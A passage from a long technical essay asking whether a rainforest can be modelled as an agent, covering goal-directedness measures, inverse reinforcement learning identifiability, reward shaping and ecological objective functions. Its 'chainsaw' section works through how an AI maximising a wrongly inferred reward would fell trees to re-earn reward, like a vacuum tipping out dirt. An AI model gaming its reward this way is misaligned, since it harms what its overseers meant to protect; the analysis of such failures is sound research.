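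A system that behaves randomly may still be an agent if it is limited in what it can remember or compute. In decision theory's absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver can't remember whether he has already passed a junction, and his best policy is to turn off with a certain probability each time he reaches one. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal behaviour when memory is limited, so a forest would not automatically be ruled out as an agent because some of its behaviour is random.

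### Beliefs that hang together

Another way to exclude silly attributions is to require the beliefs to make sense over time. If an observer attributes a belief to the forest today, the belief they attribute to it tomorrow should be today's belief updated on any information the forest received in between.

For a system with unlimited memory, requiring an attribution to keep fitting over time excludes nothing. McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution fits at one moment, an updated version of it will fit at the next. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose its first move succeeds nine times in ten, but the system can't tell whether it did. After a success, only action A would bring another, and after a failure, only action B would bring a first one. The system should choose B, even though A is nine times as likely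 to work, because a second success adds nothing.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the decision model from the first section with part of the state hidden from the agent. Their observer assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal physical state *m* of the system. The belief is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of some imagined world. Whenever an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the old one updated by Bayes' rule. The system's output ω(m) must also be the best action for its current belief:

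ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

They illustrate this with a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the machine's confidence that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is "certain" of state 2. It takes action 1, after which the two hidden states are equally likely. It then receives an input that has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule puts the probability of state 1 at 1/4, and the machine's formula also gives 0.25. The machine switches actions when the number reaches 0.1188, which matches a known optimal solution to the problem.

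This test checks consistency and doesn't compare predictions, so a system can pass even when a device description would be simpler. The broken thermostat from the previous section passes because an observer can imagine a world with only one hidden state and a reward for the one output the thermostat always gives. In that world, the thermostat has nothing to learn and always takes the best action.

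For a forest, the internal state might include the seeds lying in the soil. An observer could interpret the share of seeds from sun-loving species as the forest's estimate of how often gaps open in the canopy. After a stormy decade, more of these trees would grow and shed seeds, and the "estimate" would rise, as it should. But the forest would pass the test only if the estimate rose by exactly the amount Bayes' rule gives. The observer would also need to know the forest's physical workings in full, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. They don't claim their assumptions are realistic for living things. A monkey would very likely fail too, so we would learn little about the forest from its failure.

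### Changing what the actions do

An experimenter can learn more by interfering with the system. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposes a test of this kind, defining an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the workings of its environment change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), describes and criticises this approach. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

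Suppose a mouse has learned to go left for cheese, and an experimenter rebuilds the maze so that the left-hand passage leads away from the cheese. A clockwork mouse would keep going left, but a real one would soon start going right, which suggests that it had been going left because that led to the cheese.

A thermostat seems to fail Kenton's definition of an agent, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder. But Biehl and Virgo note that the definition takes account of how a system came to exist. The manufacturer would have wired the thermostat differently for a cooler, so its policy does depend on what its actions achieve once the manufacturing process is included.

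Testing whether a forest adapts to changed conditions is difficult because natural selection is slow. Suppose ecologists put panels over a patch of forest floor and divert half the rain for ten years, so that trees lose a larger share of their remaining water when they open their leaf pores. Leaves can adjust their pores within minutes, and a tree can grow different leaves or roots over months or years. Replacing species that need a lot of water with more drought-tolerant ones may take decades or centuries, and new adaptations have to evolve over many generations of trees. If the mix of species hasn't changed after ten years, the forest may be unable to adapt in that way, or the experiment may have been too short. A researcher needs to specify beforehand which kind of change would count as adaptation and how long it should take.

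A researcher testing for agency also has to distinguish a change in the policy from an ordinary response under the same policy. Plants often open their pores less when there is more carbon dioxide in the air, because they can take in the same amount of carbon while losing less water. If carbon dioxide is one of the leaf's inputs, the leaf may be following the same fixed rule as before, even though it looks like it is adapting to a change in what opening the pores achieves.

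MacDermott and colleagues raise a general version of this objection. Kenton's method needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, such as the rule by which actions lead to results, but it has no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that the method finds an agent in a model of the mouse with these labels, but not in essentially the same model without them.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

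MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which needs no such labels and gives a degree of goal-directedness rather than the yes or no of Kenton's method. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The observer first chooses which variables are decisions and which outcomes the goal might concern. For a given goal, she then works out how agents of every level of skill would behave, from random to perfect. At each level she uses the most random policy that achieves that level of success, so as not to assume anything more about the agent. For decisions over time, these policies have a form close to the Boltzmann model in the first section, with β as the level of skill. She picks the β that best predicts the real policy π. If there are *n* possible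 actions at each step, the score is:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choice is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

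A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. The sign of β distinguishes the two cases, so anyone planning to act on the result would need to check it. Otherwise they might learn that a forest's behaviour is closely tied to soil moisture without learning whether the forest tends to keep the soil wet or dry it out.

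The choice of variables can change the score completely. The toy forest in the previous section scores 0.69 a day for the goal of growth, which is the maximum, if the observer's model includes soil moisture, and 0 if it doesn't. The observer can also make the score too high by allowing goals that concern the system's own actions. Any deterministic system then gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that a stone can be described as believing it must follow its parabola. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer restrict goals to outcomes such as the position of the mouse or the state of the canopy.

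They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. They calculated each policy's score for the actual reward, and also used a program to search for the reward that gave the highest score.

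One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing it. But the scores from the search stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone explained its behaviour better than the actual reward did. Similarly, if a forest always regrew with the local species, a search might identify that exact mix as the forest's goal even if any closed canopy would have satisfied it.

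In another experiment, the policy chose at random some of the time. When a tenth of its choices were random, the actual reward scored only 2.4, but the search found a reward that scored 26.1. When half were random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. A high score therefore doesn't show that the search has found the right goal. The search can also miss good candidates. With a single goal square, it returned a reward that scored 34.3, although the actual reward scored 37.8.

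To calculate MEG, a researcher must be able to test other policies in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues say that observations alone are not enough. Researchers can't make the Amazon's trees open their pores on different days to see how the rain would change, so they would have to use a computer model of the forest, and the score would be only as accurate as the model.

The long timescale is less of a problem here than it was for Kenton's test. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, the system must score at least as high for the earlier outcome. If what the trees do this year affects the canopy in 2100 only through the state of the forest in 2030, a forest aiming at the canopy of 2100 must also appear to aim at some state in 2030. Researchers could check for this without waiting until 2100. However,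 the score might not apply in new conditions, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions they studied. A forest could score highly in ordinary years but behave differently in a severe drought.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure such as MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

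Some of their objections concern extreme cases. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The same happens when a stone replaces the mouse and can't move at all, or when a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. These cases don't seem very damaging to MEG. If every policy achieves the goal equally well, the score is 0, which means the behaviour provides no evidence of that goal. A hungry mouse in an empty maze may well want cheese anyway, and MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

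Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always divide a goal more finely. Similarly, a forest that closes its canopy also increases its leaf area, catches more light and shades the soil. An experimenter could separate some of these, for instance by shading a gap to see whether the forest still fills it, but could never test every distinction.

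They also point out that most of these models have one agent in surroundings that don't react to it strategically. When two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A rainforest contains a vast number of organisms responding to one another. Treating the whole forest as one system leaves these interactions out of the calculations, but assumes that the organisms behave as a unit.

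Looking inside a system for its goal may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because very different sets of numbers can do the same job. That reason is plausible, and many different mixtures of species can likewise form a closed canopy. But if the two tasks call for different outputs, anyone could run a network and see which task it performs, so its numbers must contain the information in some form. The experiment shows only that the information was hard to read.

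Every score in these tests depends on choices the observer made, so it is relative, like the passenger's velocity in the previous section, but not arbitrary. Some choices also give better predictions than others, as including soil moisture does for the toy forest, and that is a good reason to prefer them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They prefer to put systems into realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour arises and, for example, whether it persists when conditions change. Researchers could do this with a simulated forest without first deciding what its goal is.

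### Memory and adaptation

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want a criterion that doesn't depend on the observer. They reject the view that agency is relative to a frame, because agency would then be a property of someone's perspective. They also distrust tests of outward behaviour, since systems that work very differently inside can behave alike. Their criterion concerns how a system processes information, and it has three classes:

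- Class I: the output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, and the system has no memory.
- Class II: the system can store traces of past inputs, but it transforms inputs by a fixed rule.
- Class III: the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

In symbols, a Class III system with input I and output R follows a rule T that a further rule G updates:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

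The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, but it doesn't claim that all of them are. Its simulated example of a Class III system is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. Few people would call that an agent, so showing that a rainforest is in Class III would do little to show that it is one.

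A forest would probably meet this requirement, because its mix of species changes gradually, as described in the previous section. But an ecologist could also treat the number of trees of each species as part of the forest's internal state. The forest would then follow a fixed rule for how those numbers change, which would put it in Class II. She can redescribe any Class III system this way, because the updating rule G is fixed. Whether a system is in Class II or Class III therefore depends, once again, on what the observer chooses to call state and what she chooses to call rule.

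The thermostat example has a similar problem. Kagan and colleagues put classical on-off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on-off control. The switch in their simulated thermostat also flips on a fixed timer, regardless of the input. A working thermostat switches when the temperature crosses a threshold, and they say Class II rules can use thresholds.

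Their test for memory and adaptation could still be useful in a forest. They feed a system an input that rises and falls regularly and plot its output against the input. If the system has memory, the plot forms a loop instead of a single line, because the output depends on whether the input has been rising or falling. If the system is also adapting, the loop gradually shifts. The Amazon's wet and dry seasons provide a regular input, so an ecologist could plot the vapour the forest releases against the rainfall each year and see whether the loop shifts over several decades. But logging or a warming climate could also shift it, so she would have to rule those out before concluding that the forest was changing its own response.

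## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Suppose a researcher grants that the Amazon is an agent and wants to infer its goal using only a record of what it did. How much she can infer is largely a mathematical question, and a very small forest is enough of an example to work through most of it.

Picture one patch of ground that is either a *gap* or *closed*. When it is a gap, the forest can fill it, which closes the canopy by the next step, or wait. A closed patch stays closed whatever the forest does. The discount factor is 0.9, and the researcher sees the forest fill every gap at once. (The patch is an invented example, and all its numbers are own arithmetic.)

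### Why a reward of zero always fits

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are consistent with perfectly optimal behaviour. Their reward is a list R with one number for each state. Call the action that the agent takes a₁. P_{a₁} is the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state under that action, and P_a is the same table for some alternative *a*. The reward fits if, for every alternative and in every state,

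(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R is the value of each state to an agent that keeps taking the observed action. The bracket in front is the difference between the transition probabilities of the observed action and those of the alternative. The observed action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal action.

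The patch's reward is *g* when it is a gap and *c* when its canopy is closed. Staying closed for ever is worth 10*c*, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. A gap that the forest fills at once is worth *g* + 9*c*. Filling leads to a closed patch and waiting leads to a gap, so filling is at least as good as waiting if 10*c* ≥ *g* + 9*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≥ *g*. We can infer from the record only that the reward for a closed canopy is at least as high as the reward for a gap.

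Setting both to zero satisfies this. Setting every reward to zero also satisfies the general condition for any system, because multiplying a table by a list of zeros gives zeros, and 0 ≥ 0. Any other constant works too, because every state is then worth the same and no action can lead to a better one.

Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives the patch a reward of 1 when its canopy is closed and −1 when it is a gap. The rule is a sensible tie-breaker, but nothing in the forest's behaviour shows that gaps are as bad for it as closed canopy is good.

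Requiring the observed behaviour to be the *only* optimal one rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but every deterministic system still meets this requirement under some reward. Every deterministic system also passed the test in the previous section, but there the theorist had to attribute odd beliefs to it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that a suitable reward is enough, so the researcher can simply reward the forest for doing whatever it does.

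### What the forest's mistakes reveal

An agent that never makes mistakes shows which action is best for it, but not by how much. One that sometimes takes the worse action shows more, because it presumably does so less often when the mistake is expensive. *Maximum-entropy IRL* builds on this idea. It assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for keeping its choices random. The resulting policy is

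π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

where Q and V are the usual values of actions and states with the bonus included. With a constant reward, such an agent would take every action equally often, so a constant reward can't explain a forest that fills a gap nine times in ten. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* complains that the constant-reward example has left people with the wrong impression that no model can ever identify a reward.

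A good deal of ambiguity remains, though. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let the researcher pick any number v(s) she likes for each state. They prove that exactly one reward then produces the observed behaviour and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′. Suppose the forest fills a gap nine times in ten, treats its two actions alike once the patch is closed, and has λ = 1. Two choices of v give these rewards:

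| | v = 0 in both states | v = 10 when closed, 0 in a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| Waiting in a gap | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Each step under a closed canopy | −0.7 | 0.3 |

In the left-hand column, filling a gap gives a higher immediate reward than waiting, and the future makes no difference to the choice. In the right-hand column, filling gives a much lower immediate reward than waiting, but the later reward from a closed canopy makes up for it. A forest would behave identically under either reward. From its behaviour, a researcher can infer the sum of an action's present and future reward, but not how that sum is split between them. This leaves the researcher free to choose one number for each state.

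Cao and colleagues also point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent. Such a method would return something like the left-hand column even for a forest whose trees take a century to mature, and the researcher might never notice that she had made an assumption about the forest's time horizon.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

The two columns differ by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Someone assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for each step to

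R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Setting Φ to −10 for closed and 0 for gap turns the left-hand column into the right-hand one. Over a whole future, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan, so shaping can't change which plan is best.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that maximum-entropy and Boltzmann behaviour leave only one ambiguity in the reward besides shaping, however long the record. An observer can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same, and can assign any reward to outcomes that can't happen. If a filled gap is equally likely to contain palms or hardwoods, a reward of 1 for either produces the same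 behaviour as a reward of 2 for hardwoods and 0 for palms.

Perfectly optimal behaviour fits many more rewards, because any reward that makes the same actions best is consistent with it. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal agent takes each of its equally good actions some of the time. This excludes the zero reward for a forest that never waits, since under that reward waiting is as good as any other action. Most of this ambiguity is harmless if an AI only has to do what the forest already does, in the same place and with the same options, because that behaviour is optimal under every reward that fits.

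### Giving the AI a chainsaw

Flint's AI would have options that the forest never had. Consider two rewards for the patch:

- Reward A pays 1 for every step on which the forest arrives at a closed canopy or stays there.
- Reward B pays 1 each time a gap closes.

Rewards A and B both fit the behaviour of a forest that can only grow. Filling a gap immediately gives a total reward of 10 under A and 1 under B, and each step of delay reduces the total by a tenth in either case.

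An AI with a chainsaw could turn a closed patch back into a gap. If it maximises A, it lets the gap close and leaves the canopy alone, which earns a total of 10. If it maximises B, it fells the trees and lets them regrow for ever, because this earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26, while closing the gap once earns only 1. A textbook example of the same behaviour is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for picking up dirt, so it keeps tipping the dirt out to pick it up again.

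The mathematics of shaping shows exactly where the trouble comes from. Multiply B by ten, which doesn't change which plan is best, and then apply the same potential as before:

| Step | Reward A | Reward B | Ten times B, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stays a gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap closes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canopy stays closed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canopy becomes a gap | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column matches A on every step a growing forest can take. The two differ only on felling, which the forest could not do. Even a researcher who counted the forest's mistakes and knew λ could distinguish A only from B, not from ten times B. An AI maximising ten times B would fell the trees too.

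The problem extends beyond this example. Suppose a researcher collects data in one environment and the AI works in another, where an action has different consequences. Skalse and colleagues show that, whatever value she picks for that action in the new environment, some reward takes that value there and still fits all her data. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a pattern that fits today's behaviour may not hold under a new policy.

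The result holds only if the reward can vary with what happens after an action. If the researcher allows only rewards for states, B is no longer a candidate, and the AI should stop cutting trees under any reward that ranks a closed patch above a gap. This restriction is reasonable, but it assumes that the forest's goal concerns conditions rather than events. Many human goals concern events. For example, someone who loves planting trees would be unhappy with a finished forest and no more planting to do.

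Another possible response is to average the rewards. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli study how to carry an agent's behaviour over to new environments when the rewards that fit it would lead to different behaviour there. They propose planning with a centroid, an average over a set of those rewards. On the patch, the plain average of A and B favours keeping the canopy, by 5.5 to 5.26. Ten times B fits the forest's behaviour as well as B does, but averaging it with A favours felling, by 28.9 to 10. The researcher gets one answer, but it depends on the set of rewards she averages over.

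### Evidence from a second forest

She might do better by observing a second forest, where storms reopen the canopy on half the steps when it would otherwise have stayed closed. Under A, storms make filling a gap slightly less worthwhile because the canopy won't last. Under ten times B, they make it much more worthwhile because every storm creates a new gap to close.

Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a forest in the calm place fills a gap immediately 73% of the time, whether the reward is A or ten times B. In the stormy place, the rate is 67% under A and 98% under ten times B. A researcher who could count immediate and delayed fillings in both places could therefore tell the two rewards apart. Comparing places where trees grow at different speeds wouldn't help, because A and the shaped version of B assign the same reward to every step of growth, however often it succeeds.

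Suppose a researcher observes two maximum-entropy agents in sufficiently different environments, or with different discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that she can either recover the reward they share, up to an added constant, or find that no single reward fits both. The second finding could show her that the Amazon and, say, the Congo rainforest do not share a goal.

However, the theorem assumes that she already knows λ, both discount factors and the chance of every outcome. She can't look up a forest's discount factor, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that optimal behaviour doesn't reveal it, because for any other discount factor there is a different reward with exactly the same optimal policies. On the calm patch, a far-sighted forest (discount factor 0.9) that earns 1 when closed and 0 in a gap behaves just like a short-sighted one (discount factor 0.1) that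 earns 9 when closed and 8 in a gap.

Using a chainsaw is also still a new action. An AI might learn from storms how fallen trees affect the forest's reward, but it would have to assume that trees that have been cut down affect it in the same way.

### When the rationality assumption is wrong

All these theorems assume that the researcher has the right account of how behaviour follows from reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when that account is wrong. They call a behavioural model robust to a particular error if an algorithm using the model still infers a reward close enough to the true one. By one of their standards, two rewards are close enough if they rank every policy in the same order. They prove that two rewards do this exactly when they differ only by shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward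 between an action's outcomes without changing the average.

A model then tolerates an error only if the error has the same effect on behaviour as one of these harmless changes to the reward. Getting β wrong in the Boltzmann model is an error of this kind. If the researcher assumes 2 when the truth is 1, she infers rewards half their true size, and halving everything leaves the ranking alone. (The monkey's far tree changed in value relative to the nearby fig only because the observer had fixed the fig's value in advance.)

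Other errors are worse. If the researcher wrongly believes that the forest could have felled its own trees, she'll take the fact that it never did as strong evidence for A over B. Skalse and Abate mention work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on such mistakes about what an agent could have done. The list of possible actions depends on where the researcher drew the forest's boundary, so a mistake about the boundary can lead her to infer the wrong goal.

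Systematic mistakes are also a problem for the Boltzmann model, which allows only for random ones. In some tropical forests, woody climbers called lianas take over a gap and hold back the young trees for years. If this happened on the patch so often that the forest waited on half of its steps, the model would assign equal value to closing the canopy and leaving it open.

Skalse and Abate, who wrote with people in mind, think a model of human behaviour will never be completely free of such errors, except perhaps in narrow domains. Researchers can at least compare these models with data on people, and have found differences, but nobody knows what a forest's mistakes would look like.

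### Planner and reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a researcher can't learn both an agent's rationality and its reward from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations. If they are right, the same limit applies to a forest modelled as an agent.

1. Behaviour comes from a reward together with a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases and mistakes included.
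2. Any reward at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.
3. Some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward are useless ones.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the pair hardly any more complicated.
5. The pair that people would call reasonable is more complicated than the useless ones.
6. So neither the behaviour nor simplicity picks out the reasonable pair.

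The proof that any reward fits takes one line. Let the planner ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A pair that generates the behaviour can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and the useless pairs need only a few extra lines of code. One of them combines a zero reward with the planner that ignores rewards. Another pays the agent for each action it actually takes and adds a planner that looks no further than the next step. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. In a contrived one, the right pair could have a name one character long.)

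They conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complicated. They make a good case for this in humans. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person's planner would have to include a vast number of facts like this. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

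This part of the argument is weaker for a forest. "It plans well and its goal is a closed canopy" is a short description, and nobody has a long list of forest biases to add to it. But the argument about reversing signs needs no facts about human psychology, and it applies to the patch without any changes:

| Planner | Reward | What an AI with a chainsaw would do |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 for each step with a closed canopy | Keep the canopy |
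| Always takes the worst action | −1 for each step with a closed canopy | Fell the trees and keep the gap open |
| Fills gaps by reflex | None | Nothing in particular |

All three descriptions predict that the forest fills every gap. Watching it in more places doesn't help, because the descriptions agree everywhere, including in the stormy patch. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer already knows how the agent would behave in every situation. MacDermott's measure in the previous section had the same difficulty with the mouse that always fled the cheese.

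Hedging doesn't help much either. Suppose the canopy is closed and an AI doesn't know which of the first two rewards is right. If it guesses wrongly, it loses 10, whether by felling a forest whose goal was canopy or by preserving one whose goal was gaps. Tossing a coin once to decide reduces its expected loss to 5 under either reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, in general, an AI with no idea which reward is right will lose at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward, whatever it does.

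Armstrong and Mindermann can call it degenerate to say that a person acts by reflex and wants nothing, since everyone agrees that people want things. For a forest, the same explanation is roughly the device description an ecologist would give. The agent-or-device test compares a reflex with a goal, but it assumes that an agent usually takes the best action, so it leaves out agents that act against their own goals.

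### What could replace speech and shared psychology

People often agree when they judge one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. If a woman runs onto a platform as her train pulls out, onlookers conclude that she wanted to catch it, and she can confirm this. The onlookers would have wanted to catch it themselves, and they know that people often underestimate how long it takes to get to a station.

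None of this is available for the gap full of lianas. We can't find out from the forest whether it was trying to close the canopy, we don't know what being a forest is like, and we have no record of the errors forests typically make.

Effort might serve instead as evidence of what an agent values. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a way to infer a person's preferences from the state of their room. An unbroken vase is evidence that the person values it, because most other goals would not have led them to take the trouble to keep it intact. Dust on the vase is not evidence that they like dust, because dust settles regardless of what they want.

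A closed canopy is weak evidence of what the forest as a whole values, because it would also form if each tree grew only to reach the light or scatter more seeds. In this respect it is more like the dust than the unbroken vase, even though closing it takes the trees energy.

A biologist might take the missing assumption from natural selection, since organisms behave as though they were trying to leave descendants. This gives her a standard for mistakes, such as a tree opening its pores in a drought and dying. It doesn't settle the sign of the reward, because selection acts on behaviour. A plant that competently pursues growth behaves exactly like one that incompetently pursues the opposite, so selection can't favour one over the other. She would also have to assume that an organism's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, and Armstrong and Mindermann say this is certainly false of humans.

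The forest as a whole lacks even the standard that natural selection would provide, because the Amazon did not descend from parent forests that reproduced while their rivals failed to.

Studying the mechanism behind behaviour is more promising than studying behaviour alone. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) accept that behaviour alone can't reveal a reward, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values. They suggest looking at how animals evolved and how their nervous systems evaluate things. Their test case is *C. elegans*, a roundworm whose nerve connections scientists have mapped completely. Some of its sensory neurons signal the relative change in a chemical's concentration as the worm moves, and the worm steers by that signal. It can link one cue to another but, according to Sennesh and Ramstead, not across time,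 so a researcher doesn't have to guess what it expects to happen later.

This is still a proposal, but it adds a kind of evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument leaves out. A researcher who finds such a signal can alter it and see whether the worm changes direction. She could still interpret the signal as a penalty and the worm as a very poor planner, but she would have little reason to if the signal also guided the worm towards food when it was hungry. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging in bees and singing in birds as examples of behaviour that IRL might help to model, and biologists can likewise study these animals' nervous systems and offer them choices.

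The nearest equivalent in a forest to the worm's signal is probably the light that reaches a seedling in a canopy gap. As the seedlings grow towards the light, they shade the ground and eventually block the light that started their growth. If light is the reward, each seedling is rewarded separately, and together they use it up. Nothing in this mechanism measures whether the canopy is closed.

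## When an ecological community minimises a single function

The seedlings in a gap close the canopy, although none of them measures it. Ecologists have found a more exact version of this in models of competing species, where a whole community can settle at the minimum of one quantity that no organism in the model tracks. They found it by studying equations for how organisms eat and reproduce, without using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

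An *objective function* is a quantity that a community's equilibrium minimises or maximises, whether or not anything is pursuing that result. If the Amazon had one, a researcher might hope to use it instead of inferring a reward from the forest's behaviour.

### What competition minimises

The ecologist Robert MacArthur described the best-known case in *Species Packing, and What Competition Minimizes* (1969). In his model, species compete only by eating the same renewable foods. Suppose beetles and caterpillars in one part of a forest both eat the leaves of vines and shrubs. The plants grow back, but more slowly as they approach the largest amount the ground can support. Each insect population grows when its members eat more than they need to stay alive, and shrinks when they eat less.

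In symbols, N_i is the population of insect *i* and R_α is the amount of plant α:

dN_i/dt = e_i N_i ( Σ_α w_α c_iα R_α − m_i )

dR_α/dt = (r_α / K_α) R_α (K_α − R_α) − Σ_i N_i c_iα R_α

Here c_iα is how readily insect *i* finds and eats plant α, w_α is the plant's food value, m_i is how much food the insect needs to stay alive, and e_i sets how fast surplus food turns into new insects. For the plant, r_α is its growth rate when it is scarce, and K_α is the most of it the ground can support.

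MacArthur assumed that plants recover much faster than insect numbers change. The amount of each plant then depends only on how many insects there are at that moment, which leaves equations for the insects alone. As long as no plant dies out, those equations always move the populations in a direction that lowers

Q = ½ Σ_α (K_α w_α / r_α) ( r_α − Σ_j c_jα N_j )² + Σ_j m_j N_j

The first part of Q is large when the plants could produce a lot of food that no insect eats. The second part is the food that the insects need just to stay alive. More insects reduce the first part and increase the second, and the community settles where the total is lowest.

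*Path-integral solution of MacArthur's resource-competition model for large ecosystems* (2021) gives the rate at which a function like this changes over time:

dL/dt = − Σ_i (dn_i/dt)² / n_i

Squares and population sizes can't be negative, so L never rises. L also has only one minimum, so the community ends up with the same number of each species, whatever numbers it starts with.

### The smallest disturbance

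MacArthur found similar functions for two other models but couldn't say what they meant ecologically. Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, found a meaning by looking at the food instead of the animals eating it. They start from the amounts of food there would be with no consumers at all, and define *d* as a measure of how far the consumers have moved the environment away from that state. For MacArthur's model it is

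d = ½ Σ_α (w_α r_α / K_α) (K_α − R_α)²

A stable community provably minimises *d*, subject to the constraint that no species in the region could still increase. The proof requires the species to affect one another symmetrically.

One of their examples has two consumers and two foods. With its numbers, the vines could reach 4.8 units and the shrubs 2.85 if there were no insects. The beetles' values of *c* are 0.5 for vines and 0.3 for shrubs, the caterpillars' are 0.4 and 0.6, and *r*, *m* and *w* are all 1. (The insects are invented, and the results below follow from these numbers by arithmetic.)

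If V is the amount of vines and S the amount of shrubs, the beetles increase only when 0.5V + 0.3S is above 1, and the caterpillars only when 0.4V + 0.6S is above 1. When both populations are present and steady, both sums must equal 1, which gives 1.67 units of vines and 0.56 of shrubs. The insects must also eat each plant as fast as it grows back, which requires 0.39 units of beetles and 1.15 of caterpillars.

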